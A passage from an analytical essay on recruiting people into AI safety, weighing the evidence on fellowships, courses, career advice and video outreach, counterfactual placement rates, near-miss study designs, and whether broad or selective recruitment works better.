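form and trusted reference: 0.8² × 2 = 1.28 standard deviations

Even without favouritism, an able applicant with connections looks more than twice as far above average as an equally able stranger. With 20 applicants for each place, that difference will usually decide who is chosen. Connections hurt weak applicants, because a frank reference reveals their weakness, while a stranger with the same ability looks closer to average.

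The whole system relies on trust in the same way. MATS asks advisers to rate would-be mentors and keeps the advisers' names private so that they will be honest, as its staff explain in the discussion of *MATS mentor selection*. The mentors then choose the fellows, and employers later hire fellows largely on the mentors' recommendations. This is a reasonable way to save busy experts time, but a talent that the first few assessors don't appreciate has little chance of getting through. People who never had a student group or a friend in the field lose most. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that personal connections are the most promising way into a first job for operations staff and other generalists, because few fellowships take them.

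Some improvements would take little money or time. Zurek proposes that programmes tell narrowly rejected applicants how close they came, and let them skip the first stage of applying elsewhere. A short paid task could also provide some of the evidence about an unknown applicant that a referee provides about a well-connected one, though somebody would have to mark it.

Finding out how many able people the field rejects is harder. Thomas-Walters checked 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and found that none had published any follow-up of rejected applicants. When a commenter there suggested choosing one round partly by lottery, Kidd objected that MATS's mentors are volunteers who will only work with people they want, and that even slightly weaker fellows could waste the time of the best ones.

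Without any work from the mentors, MATS could check which of the applicants it rejected between 2022 and 2025 have since published good safety research or got a job in the field. Each low scorer who succeeded was probably rejected by mistake, or at least improved faster than the selectors expected. Finding no successes would prove much less, because rejection itself changes what people do. The Yale organisers knew of only about three rejected students who later became involved in their group, and all three had applied again and got in.

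## Which kinds of outreach bring people into the work?

About 80% of former MATS fellows now work in AI safety or security, according to MATS. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, reports more than 80% for its first group of Astra fellows. LASR Labs in London has claimed 90%, and Talos, a European policy programme, 70%. Some of these people might have entered the field without a fellowship, so the percentages don't measure how many people the fellowships brought in.

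But a placement rate also includes people who would have found such jobs without help. Thomas-Walters, who audited 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, points out that a placement makes the field bigger only if the person would not otherwise have found such a job and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good.

Suppose 80 of a fellowship's 100 alumni work in the field. If 60 of them would have got in anyway, the fellowship changed the careers of 20 people. If employers would have filled 15 of those 20 jobs with someone equally good, the field gained five workers:

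80 − 60 − 15 = 5

The fellowship could still truthfully advertise a rate of 80%. It might also have helped the other 60 start sooner, but that adds to the field's work only if their jobs would otherwise have gone unfilled or been filled by someone worse.

Every programme in the audit that mentions its counterfactual effect relies on participants' own opinions of it. Only two publish the response rate for the survey behind their results.

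### Student groups and programmes for teenagers

Student groups reach undergraduates, often at selective universities. They introduce some students to the problem but, judging by the Harvard stories, do more to persuade students to work on it. Groups that students run themselves need little money.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety tried to compare such efforts. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes a model of how many extra quality-adjusted years of research each programme would produce. Student groups and paid undergraduate research scored well above Atlas, a programme for high-school students. They also compared well with paying a good scientist for a year, or a doctoral student for five, to study trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model.

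These results depend on guesses about what people would have done otherwise, and some are hard to believe. In the same series of models, a $65,000 competition to detect trojans was worth 26 years of research, while a $5,200 social event at a machine-learning conference was worth 150. A social event may well achieve more than a competition if the right people attend, but 150 years is equivalent to five people each spending 30 years on research they would not otherwise have done.

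Funders have accepted weaker evidence than this. Kairos, which supports student groups and mentoring programmes, raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

Programmes for teenagers try to introduce people to these ideas a few years earlier. Only three of Open Philanthropy's survey respondents who had met the ideas by age 18 wished they had met them later. Rose counted such answers in favour of high-school outreach, but the survey mostly left out people who had lost interest since their teens.

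Timing is another difficulty with teaching teenagers. Someone who is 16 in 2026 will probably finish a first degree in about 2031. Ryan Kidd of MATS expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, and if he is right, most of today's teenagers will arrive too late to help with the hardest part of the work. Teaching them makes more sense to anyone who expects slower progress, or who wants more people in biosecurity in the 2030s.

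### Introductory courses

BlueDot Impact runs the best-known introductory courses on AI safety. It began in 2021 as reading groups at Cambridge and has since raised $71 million and trained more than 10,000 people. Its students have usually heard of the problem already, but the course gives them hours of reading and discussion, which sometimes leads them to change careers.

The best figures are for the 2022 course on AI alignment, which cost £440 per student. The organisers accepted 342 of 450 applicants, and 18 of those accepted were already working on AI safety. Two years later the staff looked up all 342 online and sent them a survey. They found 123 who worked on AI safety more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

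The staff then compared people's later careers with the plans in their applications. Of the 105, 20 had expressed no interest in a career in AI safety, and the staff believed most of these would not have entered the field without the course. The other 85 had wanted to enter already, so the staff credited the course with speeding them up. The cost of a new worker depends heavily on whom one counts:

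| Whom one credits to the course | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the field two years later | 123 | about £1,200 |
| Everyone who entered after the course began | 105 | about £1,400 |
| Those who had shown no interest in such a career | 20 | about £7,500 |

Even the last row may overstate the course's effect. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and some people with no interest in AI safety that January would surely have become interested by 2024 without a course. The row could also understate the effect, because some of the 85 might have wanted to join the field for years without managing to. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested, so its organisers will never know which later steps it caused. Looking up the 108 applicants who got no offer would have given at least a rough idea.

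BlueDot's more recent figures are less informative. Thomas-Walters found that BlueDot advertised that 25% of graduates were in "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such a role or explain how it calculated the figure.

ML4Good's short residential courses cost more per head, at about €1,500. A course costs about €30,000 for around 20 participants and gets 130 to 150 applications. After reading the audit, ML4Good published an assessment that it had previously shown only to a funder, including the survey's response rate and the full cost of each outcome. ML4Good has no comparison group yet but hopes to have one for its next course.

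TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time programme for people who cannot put a job or degree on hold or leave their families for months. For those who are already persuaded, a timetable they can manage may do more to bring them into the work than any further argument about AI.

### Career advice and headhunting

80,000 Hours works on nearly every factor. Its website and podcast introduce people to the problem, its advisers help them decide what to do, and its job board and headhunters connect them with employers. In 2024 it spent about $10.4 million and had the equivalent of 37 full-time staff. It has since grown to 50.

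In 2024 its advisers received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls. People rated the calls 6 out of 7 for usefulness, but this rating doesn't measure whether they did anything differently afterwards.

The evidence on the job board is better, because 80,000 Hours asked employers. For its *Half-year update* on the second half of 2025, it surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements through the board. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates had come through the board. Many of these people might have seen the same vacancy elsewhere, though the true number of placements is probably higher than 181. Employers also received more weak applications through the board than the year before.

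Headhunters address Thomas-Walters's second question more directly. 80,000 Hours gives a hiring manager a list of promising people and later checks whether the organisation already knew of the person it hired. In the first half of 2025, it counted 15 hires who had not applied and whom the organisation had not been considering. 80,000 Hours thinks those jobs would probably have stayed empty otherwise.

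Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours ran 491 searches for job candidates and knew of 24 placements that these had helped bring about, roughly one for every 20 searches. A search used to take two to five hours, so each known placement took at most about 100 hours of searching. That is very little time, although it leaves out the years spent getting to know the candidates. AI has since cut the human effort to as little as five minutes for some searches, but 80,000 Hours has shifted back towards searches that people run with AI's help, because it would rather do a few excellent ones for the most important employers.

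The field's own recruiters also miss many candidates. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours, the field's main career adviser, reported that roughly half of the people hired for jobs it had sought candidates for were never in its database. It is probably also missing many suitable people who never applied.

### Books, podcasts and video

Mass media reach the most people for the least money, but it is very hard to tell what those people do next. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships between 2023 and mid-2025. Its newsletter grew from about 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 two years later. 80,000 Hours then concluded from an internal analysis that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising people cheaply enough, and cut its spending on them. It kept giving away books, about 32,000 in 2024.

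The clearest evidence against broad advertising is that 80,000 Hours cut back on it despite having good reason to be pleased with its growth. But 80,000 Hours has not published the analysis behind that decision, and the people it considers promising may be a narrower group than the field needs.

The most detailed public estimates for video come from Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. They gathered viewing times and costs for a number of channels, partly from the creators and partly by estimating them, and then calculated:

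quality-adjusted minutes per dollar = minutes watched × audience × fidelity × message ÷ cost

The audience weight is 1 for a random person and higher for someone who is more influential or at a turning point in their career. Fidelity measures how well a video explains its subject, compared with an average video by the YouTuber Rob Miles. The message weight ranges from −1 to 1, depending on how much the person doing the calculation agrees with the video.

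Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote an existing video buys about eight unadjusted minutes per dollar. The best results came from channels that earned their own money and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and very short clips did worse.

The results depend heavily on the weights. People watched about 31.6 million minutes of Miles's videos, which cost an estimated $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar before any adjustment. Abramovitch and Chen then gave his audience a weight of 12. They had asked around 50 people about AI safety YouTubers, and everyone named him first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of him.

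The raw data are disputed too. The maker of a short-clip channel said his viewing figures were ten times too low and his costs three times too high. With his numbers, the channel's score rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch stood by the costs because he had counted every creator's unpaid time the same way.

*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* accepts the three weights but argues that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. That seems right for recruitment. The first long video on 80,000 Hours' channel AI in Context cost about $126,000, including staff time, and had 5.1 million views by September 2025, or about 2.5 cents per view. If it led five viewers to become safety researchers, it cost about $25,000 per researcher, plus the cost of their training. The video could therefore be an excellent investment if it recruited one viewer in a million and a poor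 one if it recruited nobody, but the view count would be the same in both cases.

Asking people how they got in doesn't fully solve the problem, because most of them had several influences. In *Experience report*, a project manager from India who lives in Germany describes learning from the 80,000 Hours book that AI governance was a career, then finding an ML4Good course on the 80,000 Hours job board and applying. If the manager gets a job in the field, the book, the board and the course could each be credited with a placement, and the total would show three new workers instead of one.

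### Research fellowships

Fellowships reach people who already care enough to fill in a long application. They mostly change the last factor of the model, because they give newcomers supervision and a reference that employers trust. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, and also paid for housing, meals, travel and staff, so a 12-week place cost well over $27,000. About three quarters of fellows continue into a paid extension of 6 to 12 months.

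Only 12.4% of the 647 fellowship alumni in Clay's data had done an earlier fellowship. The profiles don't show how many had taken a course or belonged to a student group, and the older alumni had few fellowships to choose from. Even so, the advanced programmes seem to take most of their people from outside the fellowship system. By a rough estimate, 4.5% of the alumni had taken jobs outside the safety teams at leading AI companies, where they may be speeding up the technology.

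The reliability of a placement rate depends partly on who answers the survey. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, and of the 72 who responded (46%), 78% were doing alignment work. Well over a third of that group were researching independently, without an employer. The share among everyone surveyed would be 36% if all the nonrespondents had left the field and 90% if they had all stayed. Public profiles suggest that the true share is in the upper half of that range.

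The same survey found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this keen are the most likely to have entered the field without MATS, so MATS may be crediting its programme with results that come from choosing people well.

Kidd replied that the main aim of MATS is to get talented people into the field as fast as possible. He pointed to alumni's own estimates, in which about 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. He also cited the 78% who said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that combines quite different degrees of confidence.

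In a MATS survey of 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 32 said the fellowship had helped by improving their research or technical skills, 30 by strengthening their CV, 24 by giving them new professional connections and 21 by providing a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a better CV or reference may only help one applicant beat another, unless it lets an employer recognise somebody it would have wrongly rejected. Respondents were probably more successful and engaged than other alumni.

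AI Safety Camp, a cheaper programme that puts newcomers into project teams for several weeks, commissioned an outside assessment. Holton and Yagudin traced 101 participants from three rounds, identified those who went on to do more safety research, and judged whether each would have succeeded without the camp. Holton estimated that 5 to 10% of participants became researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

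That figure is far below the placement rates that other programmes advertise, mainly because it is meant to exclude people who would have entered the field anyway. The judgements are still guesses, and Yagudin had attended the camp, though Holton investigated independently. Kidd noted that the camp had trouble raising money and so had more reason than richer programmes to commission such a study. He said that Coefficient Giving has studied MATS in detail but has never published the results.

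The fellowship at the AI company Anthropic partly serves as a hiring process. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic says that over 65% have published work from it, and that 25 to 50% of participants in earlier rounds received a full-time job offer. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, cites an acceptance rate near 1.6%. People selected at that rate would have had good prospects without the fellowship, so these results are weak evidence of its effect.

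### Programmes for experienced people

Experienced recruits could do the most to relieve the shortage of supervisors, and several organisations started programmes for them in 2026. The most generous, the Anthropic Residency, offers professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers six weeks to six months of paid research with a mentor. Applicants need no background in machine learning. The residency pays at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000, so a three-month placement costs $87,500 to $125,000 in salary.

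The pay removes one obstacle to changing fields, and the short placements let a professor try the work without resigning. Applications closed on 22 November 2026, so there are no results yet. Future results will need careful interpretation because Anthropic's stated aim is for residents to be able to continue in "AI research", which includes more than safety.

MATS also has a residency for researchers who already have a substantial body of work. It will take up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months, starting in early 2027. One track is for academics and industry researchers who need time to redirect their work towards safety, and another is for people founding new organisations. Larkin gives the salary as $155,000 to $285,000 a year.

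At least two programmes are aimed at security specialists. The *AI Security Fellowship* is a four-month, part-time research programme that experienced cybersecurity professionals can do remotely. M3, a newer programme, pays senior security professionals. It grew out of the Generator Residency, a summer programme in Berkeley for people who do organisational work in AI safety. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes a free three-day workshop that two other residents, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, set up for mid-career and senior people considering a move. None of these has published results.

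High Impact Professionals (HIP), an older organisation, needed the equivalent of only 1.6 full-time staff to deliver all its programmes in 2025. It covers every cause that effective altruists favour, so only some of the people it helps will go into existential risk. HIP estimates its own effect, and it removed a few career changes from its earlier totals because they had never happened.

Something similar has begun on a small scale in biosecurity. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (2025) reports that the Council on Strategic Risks, a security institute, hosted its first mid-career international fellows with a German military institute for microbiology. Mid-career fellows have often worked on dangerous pathogens for years and need contacts or a wider view of the problem more than a new profession.

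### What happened to the people who narrowly missed a place?

A better way to measure a fellowship's effect is to compare the people it barely accepted with the people it barely rejected, which statisticians call a regression discontinuity design. Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70. Applicants with 69 and 71 are probably about equally good, because the scores are imprecise. If 75% of those just above the line work in the field 18 months later, compared with 55% of those just below, the programme probably raised the chance that applicants near the line would work in the field by about 20 percentage points.

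Researchers have already used this method to study early-career science grants and a start-up accelerator. Thomas-Walters proposes it for AI safety. The main outcome would be whether applicants work full-time in the field after 18 months, and the second would be their publications. Programmes already have old application scores, and much of the other data they need is on LinkedIn. They would need applicants' consent or another legal basis, and should settle their definitions before anyone sees the results.

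None of the audited programmes has done this. The nearest example Thomas-Walters found in effective altruism was a 2024 study by Fodor and Tidmarsh, which compared how people who had attended an EA conference changed over time with how people who had not attended one changed.

The main practical problem is that the groups are small. To have a good chance of detecting the difference between 80% and 60%, a study needs about 80 people on each side of the line, or about 290 if the difference is between 80% and 70%. Most programmes would have to pool their data. MATS could almost manage alone, since the 126 people who got offers in summer 2026 and the 63 on its waiting list would be just enough to detect a 20-point gap after allowing for how highly the teams had ranked each person.

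A near-miss study would also measure a narrower effect than many people expect. Rejected applicants often get into another fellowship, so MATS might appear to make little difference even if fellowships as a whole matter a lot. The result would also apply only to people near the cutoff. A commenter who selects people for ML4Good said that its courses exist mainly for the best three participants out of 15, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the fifteenth person with the sixteenth wouldn't measure how much a course helps those three.

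Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to applicants near the admissions cutoff. That may be true of getting a job, but it is less convincing for founding an organisation. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he runs, almost certainly would not exist without MATS. If he is right, one exceptional fellow created jobs for many others, and a study of near-misses would probably have left him out.

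Kidd objects that experiments take too long when AI is advancing so fast. In the comments on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, the grantmaker Claire Zabel similarly argues that estimates of what works in AI safety go out of date quickly, whereas one study behind GiveWell's charity recommendations took eight years. These are good reasons not to wait for a perfect trial in 2030, but a programme could still look up the people it rejected in 2023 and 2024, which would take a few weeks and disrupt no one's fellowship.

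Tracking applicants can't show whether someone else would have done the job equally well. To find out, Thomas-Walters suggests asking the hiring manager, as soon as the job is filled, who the other finalists were and what the organisation would have done if the person hired had not applied. If most managers had a second candidate they liked nearly as much, the field has little to gain from more applicants for that kind of job.

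### Matching the method to the shortage

The cost of reaching or training one person varies enormously:

| Method | Cost per person |
|---|---|
| AI in Context's first long video | about 2.5 cents per view |
| BlueDot's 2022 alignment course | £440 |
| ML4Good's residential course | about €1,500 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | over $27,000 |
| Anthropic Residency, three months | $87,500 to $125,000 in pay |

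The cheapest kind of outreach is the best one only if it addresses what is holding the field back. If talented people haven't heard of the problem, broad publicity makes sense, as long as it leads them to something longer than a video. Most Americans have heard that AI could kill everyone, so more publicity about this in the US would add little unless it sent people to a course or a conversation. Publicity might still help a lot in recruiting people to work on engineered pandemics, or in countries where AI risk rarely makes the news.

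If people have understood the argument and still don't join the field, publicity will mostly repeat what they already know. Part-time courses, trial placements and career advisers address the reasons they may have for staying in their current work. For mathematicians, a well-defined problem to work on might be more effective than any of these.

When the ability is rare, one option is a targeted search, but this works only if recruiters can identify the right people in advance, which Yudkowsky doubts. Dewi Erwan, the head of BlueDot, has invited MATS fellows to work on winning over particular groups, and MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* gives mathematical olympiad winners, elite military units and product managers at fast-growing start-ups as examples. Headhunting and well-paid residencies are other forms of targeted search.

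If they aren't, broad publicity may reach them more cheaply than one would think. Suppose one person in 100,000 has the ability. A video that 5.1 million different people watched would reach about 51 of them, for about $2,500 each. The hard part would be recognising those 51 among everyone who got in touch, and a fellowship whose selectors were as fallible as most would miss many.

Where the main limit is how many new people the field can absorb, publicity and searching for juniors don't help much, and money is better spent on supervisors, research managers and new organisations. The residencies for experienced people are a small start. If all 30 people a year at the MATS Residency became supervisors and each took on three juniors, they would create 90 training posts, while at least 2,000 people in the field are finishing research fellowships this year.

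## Should recruitment be broad or selective?

Once recruiters know what kind of worker the field needs, they have to decide how many people to tell. Broad recruitment uses videos, advertisements and open courses to reach anyone who might listen. Selective recruitment approaches chosen people, or relies on friends, invitation-only workshops and forums that mostly insiders read. How many applicants to accept is a separate decision. In 2022 MATS turned away two thirds of its applicants, and a year later it was still advertising mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety chat groups, on a few job boards, and on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

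### A field that recruits its friends

Much of the case for broad recruitment is that people predict talent badly and chance spreads the idea of existential risk unevenly. If fairly good selectors miss most of the best applicants, recruiters who choose whom to approach will probably do no better. Broad recruitment should also bring in more varied people than recruiting through friends, who tend to resemble one another.

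Suppose that half of all suitable people are physicists and half are lawyers, but that nine in ten people now in the field are physicists. They recruit by recommending friends, and 95% of anyone's friends share their profession. The share of physicists among the next recruits is:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%

If each round of recruits recommended the next in the same way, the fifth round would still be 74% physicists, even though nobody preferred physicists to lawyers. An advertisement that reached both professions equally would immediately bring the share down to 50%.

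AI safety has a network of this kind. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who work in the same few buildings as their funders and often live with and date one another. Coefficient Giving funds both Transformer and much of the field, which makes the criticism a little more credible.

People in a close circle can share the same mistakes. Transformer cites researchers who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with ape-language experiments of 50 years ago, in which hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' signs. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers studying the insides of AI models keep rediscovering old methods. Naomi Saphra, who does such research at Harvard, likened academics' past suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".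 The field may therefore put off the outsiders best able to correct its errors.

People usually defend hiring friends by saying it saves time. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, told Transformer that he had to vet strangers from the beginning but could just message someone he knew. That saving matters in a field short of senior staff. Safety researchers also built their own network partly because most academics dismissed the subject until recently. These are reasons to hire a friend when time is short, but they don't justify not telling strangers about the job.

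The network is also concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, so people elsewhere have good reason to complain. Rachel Weinberg, who founded the AI conference The Curve, says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that she probably wouldn't have felt qualified to start it if she had lived outside the Bay Area. Before Ryan Kidd joined MATS, he was helping to run an EA group in Queensland, and two research organisations rejected him. He credits a workshop in Berkeley, which was selective but looked for people overseas, with bringing him over from Australia and introducing him to leading researchers and funders.

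No one seems to have counted the people kept out by distance, visas or travel costs. Mathematical olympiad records suggest there could be many, since contestants from poorer countries were less likely to continue in mathematics than equally good contestants from rich ones.

Remote programmes help. Kairos runs one that pairs newcomers with mentors online, and for summer 2026 MATS offered places in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on the mentor. But someone who takes part alone from Nairobi misses most of the contact with peers that comes from gathering in one city. In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship.

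### Ideas that change as they spread

The best-known case for selectivity comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the EA movement. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, an essay it drew on in 2017, starts from the party game in which a whispered message turns into nonsense as children pass it down a line. The essay argues that some ways of spreading an idea preserve more of it than others. A good one lets people cover many points, discuss each in depth, ask questions and change their minds without embarrassment. A long private conversation allows all four, while an argument about politics on Twitter allows none of them.

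The essay's example is "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. The full idea involves hard questions, such as who would otherwise have had the job, and one of EA's founders needed a 15-page philosophy paper to explain it. Newspapers reduced it to headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world.", and many people came away thinking EA was about making as much money as possible.

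Such a headline could do lasting harm if people who dislike the crude version refuse to listen to the better one. The essay uses a model from the philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt, also listed in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building*, that separates how much people know about an idea from how much they like it. Publicity that only makes an idea better known can win some recruits quickly and still lower the number who ever join.

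Whether a crude headline gains or loses recruits overall depends on how many people a careful explanation would otherwise have reached. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 suitable people, a careful explanation persuades 10% of those who hear it. A crude headline reaches all 1,000, persuades 2%, and makes the rest half as likely to accept the careful explanation later.

| People the careful explanation reaches | Recruits without the headline | Recruits with the headline |
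|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 400 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 69 |

The headline does harm only if people in the field could eventually have explained their work properly to more than about 400 of the 1,000. A clumsy introduction is better than none if most suitable people would never have had that conversation.

The model also assumes that bad first impressions last, and nobody seems to know how often they do. *Effective outreach* (rsturrock, 2021) only proposes a randomised trial, which would measure how open people were to EA after reading strong, weak or unrelated arguments. The histories of people in the field suggest that many bad first impressions fade. Scott Aaronson and the physicist who joined after an online chat both came round after many years, but such histories leave out people who were put off for good.

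The essay also raises the risk of dilution, in which an idea loses what made it distinctive as more people take it up, but its writer was unsure whether this was serious. A related worry is that a fast-growing field will fill with people who defer to their teachers. In 2023, MATS called this a real concern. It said that it required fellows to write a plan explaining which danger they hoped to reduce and how their project would help, and that it deliberately mixed people with opposing views. Critics and staff have since disagreed about whether its fellows got better or worse.

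*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* concedes that outreach can misrepresent ideas, alienate people who might have been sympathetic, and give influence to people who do damage, such as the founder of FTX. It concludes that outreach has done much more good than harm, but presents this as a personal best guess.

The fidelity argument has weakened for AI since 2017. Nearly all Americans who follow the news have already heard a crude version of the idea, so keeping quiet no longer protects them from it. Recruiters can still influence what those people find when they want to know more. Caution makes more sense for engineered pandemics, because the public has heard less about them and a detailed explanation could give someone dangerous ideas.

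### Does recruiting for safety speed up AI?

Anyone who convinces talented people that AI will be enormously powerful may also convince some of them to build it. This may have happened at leading AI companies. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of DeepMind, now owned by Google, to their first funder. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called him "critical in the decision" to start that company. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* says that Altman and his co-founder Elon Musk had read *Superintelligence*, and that both met Bostrom in 2015.

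The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), makes the same charge against people who did the technical work. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, helped invent a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. They meant it to make AI safer, but it also turned a program that continued text into an assistant that people would pay for. Amodei later pushed OpenAI to use ten thousand specialised chips to train one very large model when many colleagues doubted it would work.

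The main reply is that somebody else would have done all this. Altman gave this reason in a May 2015 message to Musk, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Some defenders add that a later start would have been more dangerous, because companies would have had far more computing power when they scaled up, and fewer people in charge would have worried about the risk.

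henryaj admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The early warnings surely influenced who founded these companies. They probably also brought some progress forward, since Amodei was arguing for a bet that others in the same building did not want to make, but whether by months or by years is anyone's guess.

This history is a weak argument for selective recruitment. The people who went on to found AI companies had read a serious book and talked privately with leading thinkers, which is about as careful and selective as outreach gets. Badly made videos with a million viewers have probably never led anyone to start a rival to Google.

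### Where the recruits go

Figures for ordinary recruits are more reassuring. In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, only one respondent (1.4%) said they were working to make AI more capable. A correction to the report adds two people who answered too late for the main statistics, which brings the share to about 4%. Two of the three were helping to train Anthropic's models, one of them alongside alignment work, and the third was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to help safety. In the 2025 survey, the share of MATS respondents who said they worked for an AI safety organisation ranged from 50% to 80% or more, depending on the round. Both surveys probably over-represent people who stayed in the field.

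Clay's LinkedIn data, which don't depend on survey responses, suggest that roughly 4.5% of fellows were in non-safety jobs at leading AI companies. If about 80% went into safety, that is about 18 safety workers for every person who may be speeding AI up. MATS guessed in 2023 that one more typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten typical researchers speeding AI up, because so much of those researchers' work was pointless and so many easy problems in safety remained. Even if the reverse were true, and each person speeding AI up cancelled the work of ten safety researchers, the fellowships would still do more good than harm, since every 100 fellows would include 80 safety workers and the 4.5 in other jobs would cancel the work of 45.

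But many of the 80 would have entered safety anyway. Suppose a fellowship added only five safety workers per hundred fellows and also led four or five people into other AI work they would not otherwise have done. If each of them offset one added safety worker, the fellowship would have little or no net benefit. MATS argues that it leads very few people into such work, because most of its fellows were already studying machine learning or a related subject and would have ended up in AI regardless.

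Averages may also miss the recruits who have the largest effects, good or bad. An exceptional recruit could found an organisation like Apollo Research, or a company that speeds up the whole industry, but a survey of 72 people would be unlikely to include anyone who did either.

Job titles are also an imperfect guide. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that progress in safety almost always brings powerful AI closer. For example, tools for looking inside a model help its developers improve it. Christiano and Amodei's training method also fits this argument well. If the argument is right, a fellowship could send every graduate into safety research and still speed up AI, so recruiters should care which problems people work on and who gets to use the results.

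MATS has tried to discourage people who mainly want a career in AI. In 2023 it paid much less than an industry internship and expected applicants to have done the equivalent of an introductory safety course. Low pay probably puts off careerists, but it also puts off people with children or debts, who are already scarce in a young field.

Saying nothing has a cost too, since outreach might have made some of the mathematicians who reportedly went to OpenAI hesitate.

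### What should recruiters say?

For years, most people who heard about existential risk also heard a good deal of moral philosophy. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022), Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who doesn't really consider himself a longtermist, argued for dropping the philosophy from introductions, because each extra strange idea gives listeners another reason to stop listening. He thinks it is enough to claim that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. Anyone who believes either claim has a reason to act, whatever they think about people born in a thousand years.

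This works less well for someone who already does other good work, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that spending $100 billion would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives on average:

$100 billion ÷ 8 million = $12,500 per life

A good malaria charity could save a life for roughly $4,500 at the time, so someone who counted only people alive today should have preferred malaria work. If the same reduction in extinction risk cost $10 billion, the cost per life saved would be $1,250, and that person should prefer reducing the risk. A longtermist would choose to prevent extinction in both cases, because it would also protect everyone who might be born later. So the philosophy matters when the cost estimates are close or unknown. It also affects which disasters to work on, since a plague that killed 99% of people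 would be about as bad as extinction for those alive now but might leave humanity a future.

Nanda also admits that people who learn only that AI and pandemics are dangerous don't learn how to compare problems, and might not notice if a bigger one came along. One commenter on *We should say more than "x-risk is high"* defended EA's principles as a proven message, whereas few people had tried the simpler one. The commenter still thought the simpler message was worth trying more often.

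Since then, the field has more or less run the trial. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* notes that many more people came to AI safety through EA before 2023, while newcomers now more often discover it directly.

In experiments, the public has mostly responded better when the danger is named. In late 2024, Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies. About 1,200 British adults read short descriptions of several causes and ideas, and liked AI safety, pandemic preparedness and the reduction of global catastrophic risks best. They liked effective altruism slightly less and longtermism far less. An estimated 70% would choose effective giving, the second least popular item, over longtermism. Among about 2,100 Americans, longtermism did badly whether they saw its name, a description or both.

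Stronger language did not always reduce support. About 1,400 Americans saw either a mild or a more controversial description of each cause. Those who read that man-made diseases could threaten to destroy humanity liked pandemic preparedness as much as those who read the mild description.

These results conflict with an earlier test, cited by a commenter in the discussion of *Long-termism vs existential risk* (2022), in which the two ideas did about equally well and AI risk did rather poorly. The two tests used different wording and different respondents, and ChatGPT came out between them. Guesswork is also no substitute for testing. Before Rethink Priorities published its results, prediction markets on six of the comparisons got four wrong.

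In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose more when the messages dealt with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives.

That is useful to a campaigner who wants voters to demand a law. A recruiter should be more careful, because someone who joins out of worry about chatbots and loneliness may reasonably want to work on those problems instead. None of these experiments measured whether anyone applied for a course or a job, and at NYU far more people liked an idea than acted on it. A better test would send different messages to comparable groups of engineers or biologists and count how many were working in the field two years later.

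### What recruits risk

Broad recruitment also takes time from people who look for work in the field and don't find it. Suppose a campaign persuades 1,000 people to look and 50 find jobs. If the other 950 each spend about seven and a half weeks on applications, as the German medical graduate who applied for 20 jobs did, they will together lose about 137 years of work.

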